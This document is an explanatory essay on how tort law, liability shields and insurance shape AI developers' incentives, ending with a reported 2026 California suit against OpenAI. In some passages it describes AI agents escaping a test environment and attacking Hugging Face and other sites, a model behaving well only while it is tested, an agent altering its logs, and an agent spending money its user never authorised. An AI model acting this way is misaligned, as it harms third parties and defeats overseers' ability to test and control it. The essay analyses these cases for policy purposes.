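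Bills in Congress would change developers' liability in opposite directions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from suits over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models, if the developers publish certain information about the models. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people bring product liability claims over AI systems under federal law. Neither appears to have become law.

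Some liability shields protect companies only if they meet a demanding standard. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that patients generally cannot bring state-law claims over the design of medical devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. The manufacturer must therefore satisfy a regulator before it gets this protection. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported requires much less, mainly that the developer publish reports and avoid acting recklessly.

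The possibility of a law protecting AI developers from lawsuits can weaken deterrence even if the law never passes. In 2005 Congress barred most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, including suits already in progress. An AI developer that sees a 30% chance of similar protection before its cases reach judgment would value $1 billion of expected damages at $700 million, and would spend less today on preventing the harm.

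## Insurers' AI exclusions and whether they add pressure or remove it

When a company loses a lawsuit, its insurer often pays the damages. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers pay 90% of the money tort victims receive. The cost of a lawsuit to a careless company therefore depends partly on its premiums and on which claims its insurer refuses to pay.

### How a liability policy pays

A business pays a yearly premium. If someone sues it over a harm its policy covers, the insurer normally hires the defence lawyers and pays any settlement or judgment up to a limit, after the business has paid the deductible. Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury, damage to property, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. It generally doesn't cover a customer's purely financial loss, such as Jake Moffatt's airfare. Companies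 buy errors and omissions (E&O) insurance for those losses.

Until recently, few of these policies mentioned AI, so an insurer would probably have had to treat a chatbot's libel like any other. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers dislike it because they never set a price for the risk. They had the same problem with hacking, which standard policies unintentionally covered. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the Lloyd's insurance market in London began requiring its members to state whether their policies covered cyber losses in some lines of business.

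Silent cover is also risky for the policyholder. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that an insurer can argue over whether the AI caused the loss, was merely a tool, or was part of the background. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy is ambiguous, which gives insurers a good reason to write explicit exclusions.

### What the exclusions remove

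An AI exclusion is a clause that removes AI-related losses from a policy's coverage. Most general liability insurers build on standard forms drafted by a unit of the data company Verisk, which introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's summary of three of these exclusions. Leung and colleagues also list a much broader exclusion filed by the insurer W. R. Berkley.

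| Form | Policy | What it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
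| Berkley PC 51380 | Directors' liability, E&O and fiduciary liability | Claims over any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI |

The CG 40 48 exclusion removes a business's cover for defamation by its chatbot, but not for a death the chatbot contributes to. CG 40 47 removes cover for both.

The phrase "arising out of" will probably cause disputes, because many American courts read it to require only a loose connection. Lyons describes an AI vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective batch, leading to thousands of identical claims. The defective goods cause the injuries, but a working system would have caught the goods first. Verisk's definition of generative AI covers any trained model that can create content or responses. The insurer could call each "pass" a response, while the manufacturer could reply that a camera checking parts generates nothing.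 Berkley's form avoids that argument because it applies to AI of every kind.

John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). That confusion could weaken deterrence, because a business that wrongly believes it is covered has no extra reason to be careful.

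### How common they are

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the most precise count, 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force in August. It is unclear how many policies each record represents. The next month, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that Verisk's exclusion was on "thousands" of policies. Millions of American businesses buy general liability insurance, so a few thousand policies would be a tiny share. Most insurers still had no wording on AI that September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

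The share is likely to grow. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to use AI exclusions, according to figures from The Information that Allen (2026) cites in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the think tank CSIS. Insurers usually add exclusions when a policy comes up for renewal, so approved exclusions take time to reach existing policies. By November, exclusions were also spreading through E&O policies, as Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*.

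These figures describe ordinary businesses such as contractors and shops. Large AI developers negotiate their own policies, and in 2025 Trout found that brokers expected existing insurance to pay for most of the AI harms seen so far, including hallucinations and copyright violations. But OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover because insurers balk at their multibillion-dollar lawsuits, according to Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Trout puts the most that any company can buy at about $20 billion, twice Weil's figure. Policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they wouldn't cover several of the catastrophes that people fear from AI.

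Google and Microsoft insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries set up to insure their parent company. The parent still bears the loss, so using a captive is close to having no insurance. A captive also has too little independence to act as a check on its parent.

### Whether a firm without cover takes more care

On an optimistic reading, a business that can't pass its losses to an insurer will take more care or demand a better model. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that stronger safety standards could spare companies from having to insure themselves against errors they can't easily quantify.

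On the pessimistic reading, a business without cover may be unable to pay a judgment against it, and no insurer will inspect it or offer it a discount for safer practice. Which reading is right depends on the size of the business and how its insurer would have set the premium. In the earlier example, $40,000 of testing cuts the chance of a $10 million harm from 1.0% to 0.4%. Suppose the harm always leads to payment and insured firms have full cover with no deductible.

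| The firm's position | What testing saves it | Does it buy the testing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uninsured, with $10 million or more | $60,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with $2 million | $12,000 | No |
| Insured, at a premium that ignores testing | $0 | No |
| Insured, at a premium that reflects the risk | $60,000 | Yes |

An exclusion makes a rich firm more careful if its insurer had been ignoring its precautions, and a poor firm less careful if its insurer had been rewarding them. In this example, an uninsured firm needs about $6.7 million in assets for the testing to be worth buying, which is more than many small businesses own. For an insured firm, the testing is worth buying only if the insurer passes on at least two-thirds of what it saves in expected claims.

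Exclusions could also reduce the number of lawsuits. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so they have little reason to sue a small company that has no insurance and few assets. The people it harms then get no compensation, and the company is less likely to have to pay even though it is no safer.

Most of the businesses affected are deployers. A shop that loses its AI cover might ask for a more accurate model, but it might equally stop using AI or accept the risk. It has little chance of passing a loss back to the developer, because developers' contracts cap liability and offer only narrow indemnities.

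An exclusion also applies to careful and careless businesses alike. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, therefore urges insurers to make good risk management a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI.

### Trout's test

People who know that an insurer will pay for their accidents have less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness their cover encourages. Those efforts include charging risky clients more, inspecting them, refusing to cover the worst ones and paying for safety research.

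Insurers can make a firm more careful than it would be uninsured only if something stops the firm from taking enough care. Trout therefore looks first for such distortions and then asks whether insurers are likely to correct them.

He finds little scope in small accidents that hurt a product's own customers, because customers already punish unsafe products to some extent and an insurer won't spend much on inspecting a small policy. He finds much more scope in catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where pressure from customers is weakest and founders' overconfidence matters most. By catastrophes he means rare accidents costing over $100 million, such as a model escaping during testing and committing several major cybercrimes.

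Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent spills sometimes seems to have made companies more careless, while insurance against disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to have made them safer. Pollution is still a loose guide to AI, because no check of a model's dispositions is as simple as inspecting a tank for rust.

Trout's favourite precedent is nuclear power. A specialist company, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds. In the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, meaning once a year among 400 reactors. That was the right order of magnitude, while the figure in the latest government report was once in 20,000. However, a public regulator was inspecting the same plants, so insurers weren't solely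 responsible for the industry's later safety record.

### A narrow insurance mandate

Trout doesn't expect suitable cover for AI catastrophes to appear by itself. Insurers that don't refuse outright would probably fill the policy with exclusions or charge an annual premium of more than 10% of its limit. At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost more than $2 billion a year, or about 3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The premium would be due every year, whether or not anything had gone wrong, so it would be harder to ignore than a distant lawsuit.

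He prefers a narrow mandate that would make a few leading developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and would bar pure captives. Ideally, the cover would come from a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own, because each member would have to help pay for the others' disasters. He would first let the industry form a mutual voluntarily. He warns against a broad mandate that also covered small product accidents and let companies comply with policies of around $100 million, because insurers could underprice those policies to win business.

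Even $20 billion of cover would not pay for the largest catastrophes. Trout argues that measures against insurable disasters should also make uninsurable ones less likely, to the extent that the two are related. Weil's proposal for near-miss damages rests on a similar hope.

Trout also doubts that a lack of money to pay damages is the leading developers' main problem. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is plausible, but if he is right, premiums alone are less likely to change their behaviour. Most of the benefit of insurance would have to come from the insurer's power to inspect a developer and refuse to cover it.

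Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would probably gain from wider use of AI insurance. He says he finished the research before joining and AIUC didn't fund it. Some of his conclusions don't suit AIUC, because it insures AI agents that companies sell to other businesses, and many accidents involving those agents would be the small product accidents where he finds little scope.

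### The lessons of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do as little for safety as cyber insurers did. They attribute that failure largely to how cyber insurers set premiums. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to work out how to expand cyber insurance. It hoped insurers would learn which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that took them, much as they do for buildings with sprinklers.

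The market grew, but insurers mostly didn't offer the discounts. They relied on questionnaires that asked, for example, whether a company encrypted its data, and a company could truthfully answer yes even if it did so badly. Most insurers couldn't tell good security from bad, so they based premiums on revenue and industry. A company that improved its security therefore paid about the same as before, like the insured firm in the table that gains nothing from testing.

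Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep their assessments light, and that many insurers complied to avoid losing business. Insurers also struggled to learn from their own claims, because the lawyers they hired sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place. Insurers were so unprepared for the surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 that they doubled or tripled many premiums.

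Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still because the systems are more complex, few incidents become public, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. One faulty model could also produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once, since many companies build on the same few models. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study.

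In reply, Trout points out that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously and require controls such as a second login step. Insurers can also test an AI system by attacking it, which is far cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to destruction. He argues that even crude premiums do some good, because a developer that deploys more AI pays more.

The last point is right, but a premium that rises with revenue discourages growth without rewarding a developer for looking for misaligned dispositions in its models. Trout also expects AI insurers to face fewer intelligent adversaries than cyber insurers do, "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators." That exception matters most for misalignment. A scan can find an unpatched server because the server behaves the same during the scan, but a model might recognise a test and behave well until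 it is over.

The cyber insurance record is the better guide to the policies that insurers sell to ordinary businesses today. There is little evidence on insuring catastrophes, because nobody has yet set up the kind of specialist insurer Trout wants. The two sides agree that insurers need better data and that governments should require companies to disclose more about risks and incidents.

### What the new AI insurers check

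While some insurers exclude AI, others have begun to sell cover for it. Leung and colleagues found 14 such products and add-ons. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against model drift, in which a model gets worse as real conditions diverge from its training data. In April 2025, Armilla launched a policy backed by Lloyd's that covers hallucinations and other AI liability. Coalition, a cyber insurer, covers deepfakes. Leung and colleagues worked mostly from public descriptions, so the contracts may cover less than those descriptions suggest.

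These products mostly cover harms that businesses already worry about. Their effect on alignment depends on what the insurers examine before they agree to pay. Armilla argues in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* that an insurer should distinguish between organisations with strong and weak governance. That could lead a company to keep better records and assign responsibility more clearly, but a well-run company can still deploy a misaligned model.

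In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC's founders describe a more technical approach that combines standards for AI agents with periodic audits and insurance. The company's standard, AIUC-1, covers security, privacy, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It calls for outside testers to try to make an agent hallucinate, produce harmful content or misuse its tools.

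A test of tool use could catch some bad dispositions. If the testers staged an audit, they might see the bookkeeping agent alter its logs. But they would have to think of staging one, and the agent would have to believe it was real. Testers who only checked whether it could reconcile accounts and resist malicious instructions would pass it. They would also be examining one company's product, while the disposition came from the training of the underlying model. None of these checks appears designed to find dispositions that stay hidden in ordinary use.

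Insurance law could put some pressure on a developer that already knows its model is misaligned. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, and an insurer can often cancel a policy if the applicant concealed an important risk. A developer that knowingly released a misaligned model might therefore be left without cover. An insurer could strengthen this threat by asking for the results of all tests for deception and sabotage before it sold a policy. A developer that had run no such tests would have nothing to disclose, so the insurer would also have to require the tests.

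### Allen's proposals

Gregory Allen's CSIS paper, published in September 2026, treats the exclusions mainly as a threat to the adoption of AI. Allen wants insurance to speed adoption up, and makes four proposals:

- a database of AI incidents
- a working group at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which state insurance regulators coordinate
- a federal backstop for very large losses, introduced in stages
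- licensed private organisations that verify whether AI systems are safe

The database would ease the data shortage that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, though it would contain only incidents that somebody had noticed. With a backstop, insurers might offer cover they now refuse. But if the government charged nothing for the backstop, or charged every developer the same, it would protect careless developers at the public's expense.

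The verifiers could affect alignment most directly. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains the general model, in which the government sets standards for outcomes and developers can choose to have a licensed organisation check whether their systems meet them. A developer that does so gains a mark of trust and more legal certainty. If the standards covered deception and sabotage, verifiers would have to look for dispositions that no customer had complained about.

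AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that the government would need great expertise to keep the verifiers honest, and that with such expertise it would need them less. The essay would rather rely on insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk. Its precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. But those insurers could count the fires caused by faulty wiring, and an insurer with no claims from misaligned models might not pay to look for misalignment. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests adapting the US terrorism insurance programme, which requires insurers to report data every year in an exercise that resembles a war game. If one scenario were a widely used model turning against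 its users, insurers would have to estimate their losses before anyone had filed a claim.

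## What a claimant must prove, and which harms escape proof

Developers and insurers pay for a harm only if the victim has a real chance of proving the case in court. In a civil suit, that means showing that each part of the claim is more likely than not, or more than 50% probable. A typical American design-defect claim over an AI system has six parts:

1. **Harm.** The claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates.
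2. **System.** The loss came from this defendant's product.
3. **Defect.** The product's design was unsafe.
4. **Alternative.** The developer could have used a safer design at reasonable cost.
5. **Factual cause.** Without the defect, the harm would not have happened.
6. **Legal cause.** The harm was foreseeable enough, and close enough to the defect, for the developer to be responsible.

A negligence claim is similar, except that the claimant points to careless conduct and a precaution that would have helped.

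### A suicide after long conversations

In a case like the Raines', the first two steps are easy. The parents have lost a son, and they have his conversations with ChatGPT. To show a defect, they can point to OpenAI's alleged instruction never to end a conversation. Claimants' lawyers also use the company's statements. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* treats OpenAI's post about failures in "sensitive situations" as an admission that ChatGPT is defective.

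Some safer designs are easy to describe, such as a chatbot that ends a dangerous conversation or alerts a parent. A model that flatters users less is harder to offer as an alternative, because the family can't train one to show that it works. Their best evidence may be the updated GPT-5, which gave fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests. The family would still have to show that OpenAI could have built something similar in time. California's courts make this step easier than most courts do, because once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

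Factual cause is usually the hardest element to prove. Techdirt's *Human Problems* calls tort claims against AI companies over teenagers' deaths a stretch because so many overlapping factors shape a suicide. According to AI Standard of Care's *Companion chatbots*, OpenAI argues that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years and also consulted a suicide forum. That doesn't settle causation, because a teenager already at risk may be exactly the person a safer design would have saved.

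California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a test the state's supreme court adopted in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). A substantial factor need not be the only cause, but in most cases the claimant must still show that the harm would not have happened without it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the answer will depend heavily on the facts of each case. Adam Raine's parents might persuade a jury that an alert to them would have saved him. It would be much harder to prove that a slightly less flattering model would have saved him. Claimants therefore do better to attack missing safeguards than a model's disposition, which gives developers more reason to add safeguards than to change the disposition.

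The last question is whether the person's own act breaks the chain of causation. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate choice for which nobody else was responsible, but they made exceptions. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal decision, a negligent defendant can be liable if its conduct left the victim unable to resist the impulse, but not if the victim could still control it. Hospitals and jails can be liable because they have a duty to protect the people in their care. The Raines also have a simpler argument, that suicide was foreseeable because OpenAI had safeguards meant to prevent it. The argument is strong, but no appeal court appears to have ruled on it in a chatbot case.

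Foreseeability is harder to prove when a user attacks someone else. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### An agent's error in a chain of tools

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to order medicine for a child who weighs 44 pounds. One firm's tool retrieves the weight but leaves out the unit. A second firm's model assumes kilograms and calculates a dose 2.2 times too high. A third firm's ordering tool accepts the dose because it would be safe for an adult.

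The harm is plain, but each firm can say its own part worked as described. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that this is a general problem with agents. Components that each pass a safety review can cause harm in a combination that no single party designed.

They propose measuring each party's contribution as

κ = (chance of the harm as events happened) − (chance of the harm with that party's decisions neutralised)

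In the clinic example, correcting any one of the three mistakes would have prevented the overdose, so each firm is a factual cause and scores 1. The scores add up to 3, so a court can't use them directly as shares of the damages. Hu and colleagues scale the scores down and count only harms that a party should have foreseen. The three firms would then have equal shares if all of them should have foreseen the overdose.

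The measure fails in the opposite case, where two firms make separate mistakes and either mistake alone would have caused the overdose. Correcting only one would not have prevented it, so both score 0. To avoid excusing both firms, courts treat each mistake as a substantial factor.

Real chains are messier because an agent's later steps depend partly on chance. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, simulated a four-step agent in which one step retrieved information, a later step acted on it, and the other two had no effect. One established rule assigns responsibility to the step at which the outcome became inevitable, and it selected the acting step in all 60 runs. Mahale's method assigns responsibility to the step whose own choice made the most difference, and it selected the retrieval step in 52 of those runs. Both answers are defensible, so if different firms supplied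 the two steps, the choice of method could decide which firm pays.

Yao would start with the interaction log and look for the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log can show that he authorised the outreach but not the spending, though it may not show whether the model, the agent software or a tool was at fault.

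Legal cause is also difficult to prove here, because neither the user nor the developer may have been able to foresee the exact steps the agent took. Some scholars answer that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class. Yao accepts that this can help establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't determine how to divide fault between the user and the developer.

### Why a general tendency is hard to reach

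Harm is easier to prove when a single answer caused it. The parents who blame ChatGPT for their daughter's death from epilepsy can point to a particular schedule for reducing her medication. Harm from a model's disposition is harder to prove because it may come from thousands of replies that each look harmless.

Suppose 10 in every million users would suffer some harm anyway, and a model's disposition raises the figure to 15. The disposition caused 5 of the 15 cases, but nobody can tell which 5. Each victim can show only a 33% chance that the model was responsible, which is less than the law requires, so every claim fails.

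If the disposition raises the figure to 25, it causes 15 of the 25 cases, or 60%. Now every victim may recover, including the 10 who would have suffered the harm anyway. In general, the share due to the disposition is

(risk with the disposition − risk without it) / risk with the disposition

This share is more than half only if the disposition more than doubles the risk. A federal appeals court applied that threshold in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), where families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects.

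The next table assumes 10 million users and a loss of $10 million per victim.

| Harms per million users | Total victims | Victims due to the disposition | Harm it caused | Damages if courts require more than 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 150 | 50 | $500 million | $0 |
| 25 | 250 | 150 | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The developer pays too little in the first row and too much in the second. If it reduces the risk from 25 per million to 20, it owes nothing, even though the disposition still injures 100 people. It then has no legal reason to reduce the risk further.

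A jury need not rely on average rates when there is evidence about the injured person, such as a log of the model urging them to do the thing that injured them. Without such evidence, claimants need someone to measure how often the harm occurs with the model and without it, and the public figures seldom allow this. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% that about 630,000 weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Without a comparison group, that number can't show how many of them ChatGPT made worse. OpenAI could compare similar people using different models, but the results might become the claimants' best evidence against it.

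For a latent disposition, this share is zero until the disposition shows itself.

### Market-share and proportional liability

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court heard claims over DES, a drug that pregnant women had taken and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had sold it, and the daughters couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them recover from each major manufacturer according to its share of the market, unless that manufacturer proved it had not made the pills in question.

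Market-share liability could help someone defrauded by a scammer who used an unidentified open-weight model. But market share would be a poor measure of the danger each developer created, because some models are much easier to misuse than others, whereas the DES pills were essentially identical. The doctrine also assumes that the type of product caused the injury, which the victims in the 15-per-million case can't prove.

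Proportional liability addresses that problem more directly by awarding each victim the loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. In the first row of the table, 150 victims would each get a third of their $10 million loss, for a total of $500 million. In the second, 250 victims would each get 60%, for a total of $1.5 billion. In both cases the developer pays for exactly the harm it caused, and every reduction in risk saves it money.

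Many American courts already do something similar for patients who lost a chance of recovery because a doctor missed a diagnosis, but they have rarely extended it beyond medicine. One objection is that the product did not injure most of the people who receive money in the first row. Another is that both sides would have to fight over the exact percentage, which would be expensive. The approach would be reasonable for deaths and serious injuries if good data existed, but not for a chatbot whose flattery costs each user $5.

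Hilbert suggests borrowing from compensation schemes. The American radiation scheme pays if exposure is at least as likely as not to have caused the illness, and it resolves remaining doubts in the claimant's favour. A victim with a 33% probability of causation would still fall short unless that estimate was very uncertain. The US vaccine fund is financed by a tax on each dose, and about 60% of its awards come through settlements in which the government doesn't accept that the vaccine caused the injury. This helps victims, but a flat tax on every chatbot user would charge safe and dangerous developers at the same rate. Hilbert also mentions the law on toxic waste sites, which makes polluters prove their shares of the harm. That rule would suit the clinic's overdose case, because the firms know far more about their tools than the child's parents do.

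### Logs, reruns and a model's account of itself

A chatbot user can usually download past conversations, but the developer holds most of the other evidence. Its records may show which version of the model replied, what hidden instructions it had, and whether a safety system raised an alarm. When an AI agent is involved, several firms may each hold part of the record.

The log shows what the model did once. To show that the model had a dangerous tendency, an expert would want to run the same conversation hundreds of times and count the bad answers. That requires the original model. ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-4o, so claimants may need a court to make OpenAI preserve a copy and let their experts test it. The experts would also need the hidden instructions and anything ChatGPT had remembered about the user.

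An exact replay is harder to produce than a count. Mahale points out that an investigator would need the random numbers behind an agent's choices. Even those may not be enough, because a server can give slightly different results depending on which other requests it is processing. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs, but in July 2026 the EU postponed that duty for many of them from August 2026 to December 2027.

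A model's own account of why it acted is weak evidence. The model produces that explanation the same way it produces any other text, and it usually can't inspect the computation behind an earlier answer. A leading question can also produce the answer the questioner wants. Researchers have methods for examining a model's internals directly, but Yao considers them too immature to serve as proof in a tort case.

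Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest in *Operational Agency* that courts look instead at how a system operates, treating the goals it pursues, the consequences it predicts and its safety features as evidence of its makers' intent, foresight and care. This approach is most useful when the defect is visible, such as a missing spending limit. It would help less with a disposition that appears only under rare conditions, because the court would have little to observe.

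Companies must preserve relevant records once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. In federal court, if a company permanently loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, the judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the records before telling jurors to assume they were unfavourable to the company or deciding the case against it. A developer that routinely deletes logs before anyone complains will usually escape both penalties. Short retention periods protect users' privacy but make harms harder to prove.

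### How mock jurors divide the blame

When several parties are at fault, a jury usually assigns each a percentage of the fault. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any defendant at fault, less any reduction for the victim's own fault. The difference matters when one defendant has no money. States vary in which rule they apply. California uses joint and several liability for losses such as medical bills but several liability for losses such as pain and grief.

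In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how people divide fault when an AI is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short stories, which produced 398 records. The stories involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI. They then had to divide it again without the AI, because an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault.

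Among participants who passed an attention check on both stories, 36% had blamed the AI in at least one. In 71 of the 97 records that blamed the AI (73%), at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user. Some of that shift was arithmetic, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for this, the researchers still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 records (27%).

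Two participants' answers show how much this can matter. Both assigned 10% of the blame for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then gave all of the AI's share to the deployer, bringing the deployer's share to 55%. The other raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%.

The next table applies their answers to the earlier example, in which $40,000 of testing reduces expected harm by $60,000. It assumes that every harm leads to a suit and that the user can't pay.

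| Fault of victim / deployer / user | What testing saves the deployer under several liability | What it saves under joint and several liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $33,000 | $54,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $18,000 | $45,000 |

The deployer buys the testing only under joint and several liability, and does so whichever jury hears the case. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that rule for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. The rule doesn't help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 records. It can also be harsh, because a company that is 1% at fault might have to pay almost all the damages.

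Jurors might invent fault to make a rich company pay. In the last part of the experiment, participants saw how their percentages would affect the payments under different legal rules. Only 10 of 258 records crossed a threshold that changed who could collect, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Across all the rules, the results shifted by about 4 percentage points in the victim's favour. That is reassuring, but the participants read short stories on their own, while real jurors hear from lawyers and experts and then argue with each other.

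### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes several of these steps easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, whether or not the company meant to hide anything. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a safety law meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the claimant proves a defect and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes causation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the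 claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption of causation could help the victims in the 15-per-million case if they first proved that the disposition was a defect. The developer would then have to produce the statistics to rebut the presumption. If these showed that two-thirds of the victims would have suffered the harm anyway, the victims might still lose.

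The directive also deals with some problems of shared fault. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly liable, and a third party's conduct doesn't reduce what they owe the victim, though the victim's own fault can. Contracts can't limit these claims, so a developer can't use its terms of service to cap what it owes an injured person.

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence may cover harm from some latent dispositions. But it depends on what science could have found rather than what the developer knew, so a developer gains nothing by avoiding tests that others know how to run. The developer also has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as it controls the product. On this point the directive gives developers a better incentive than negligence law does. Member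 states may remove the defence for certain products.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. The directive would not cover Jake Moffatt's airfare or damage to someone's reputation.

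A separate AI Liability Directive would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, with similar rules on disclosure and presumptions. It would have covered any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination and breaches of privacy, according to EUbusiness. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act relies on regulators and fines, and gives victims no damages.

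Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new rules to cover testing and development. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why that matters. Only people, not companies, can claim under the product directive, and a developer can defend itself by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

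## Suits over the misconduct of AI agents

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what its agents did during a test while running on models the company had not yet released. No customer had misused a product, and no contract limited what OpenAI might owe. The suit is the most direct attempt so far to use the courts against misaligned behaviour.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026, hundreds of agents escaped from OpenAI's research environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out days later, when Hugging Face told it.

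Attorney General Rob Bonta rejects the idea that the agents went "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively to finish a task, and that it deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it tested them. He also alleges that it relied on a flawed test environment and ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already got out. If that is true, this is a familiar kind of carelessness, and a judge can assess it without a theory of why the agents behaved as they did.

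*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists targets other than Hugging Face from the complaint, including the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its own passwords and keys.

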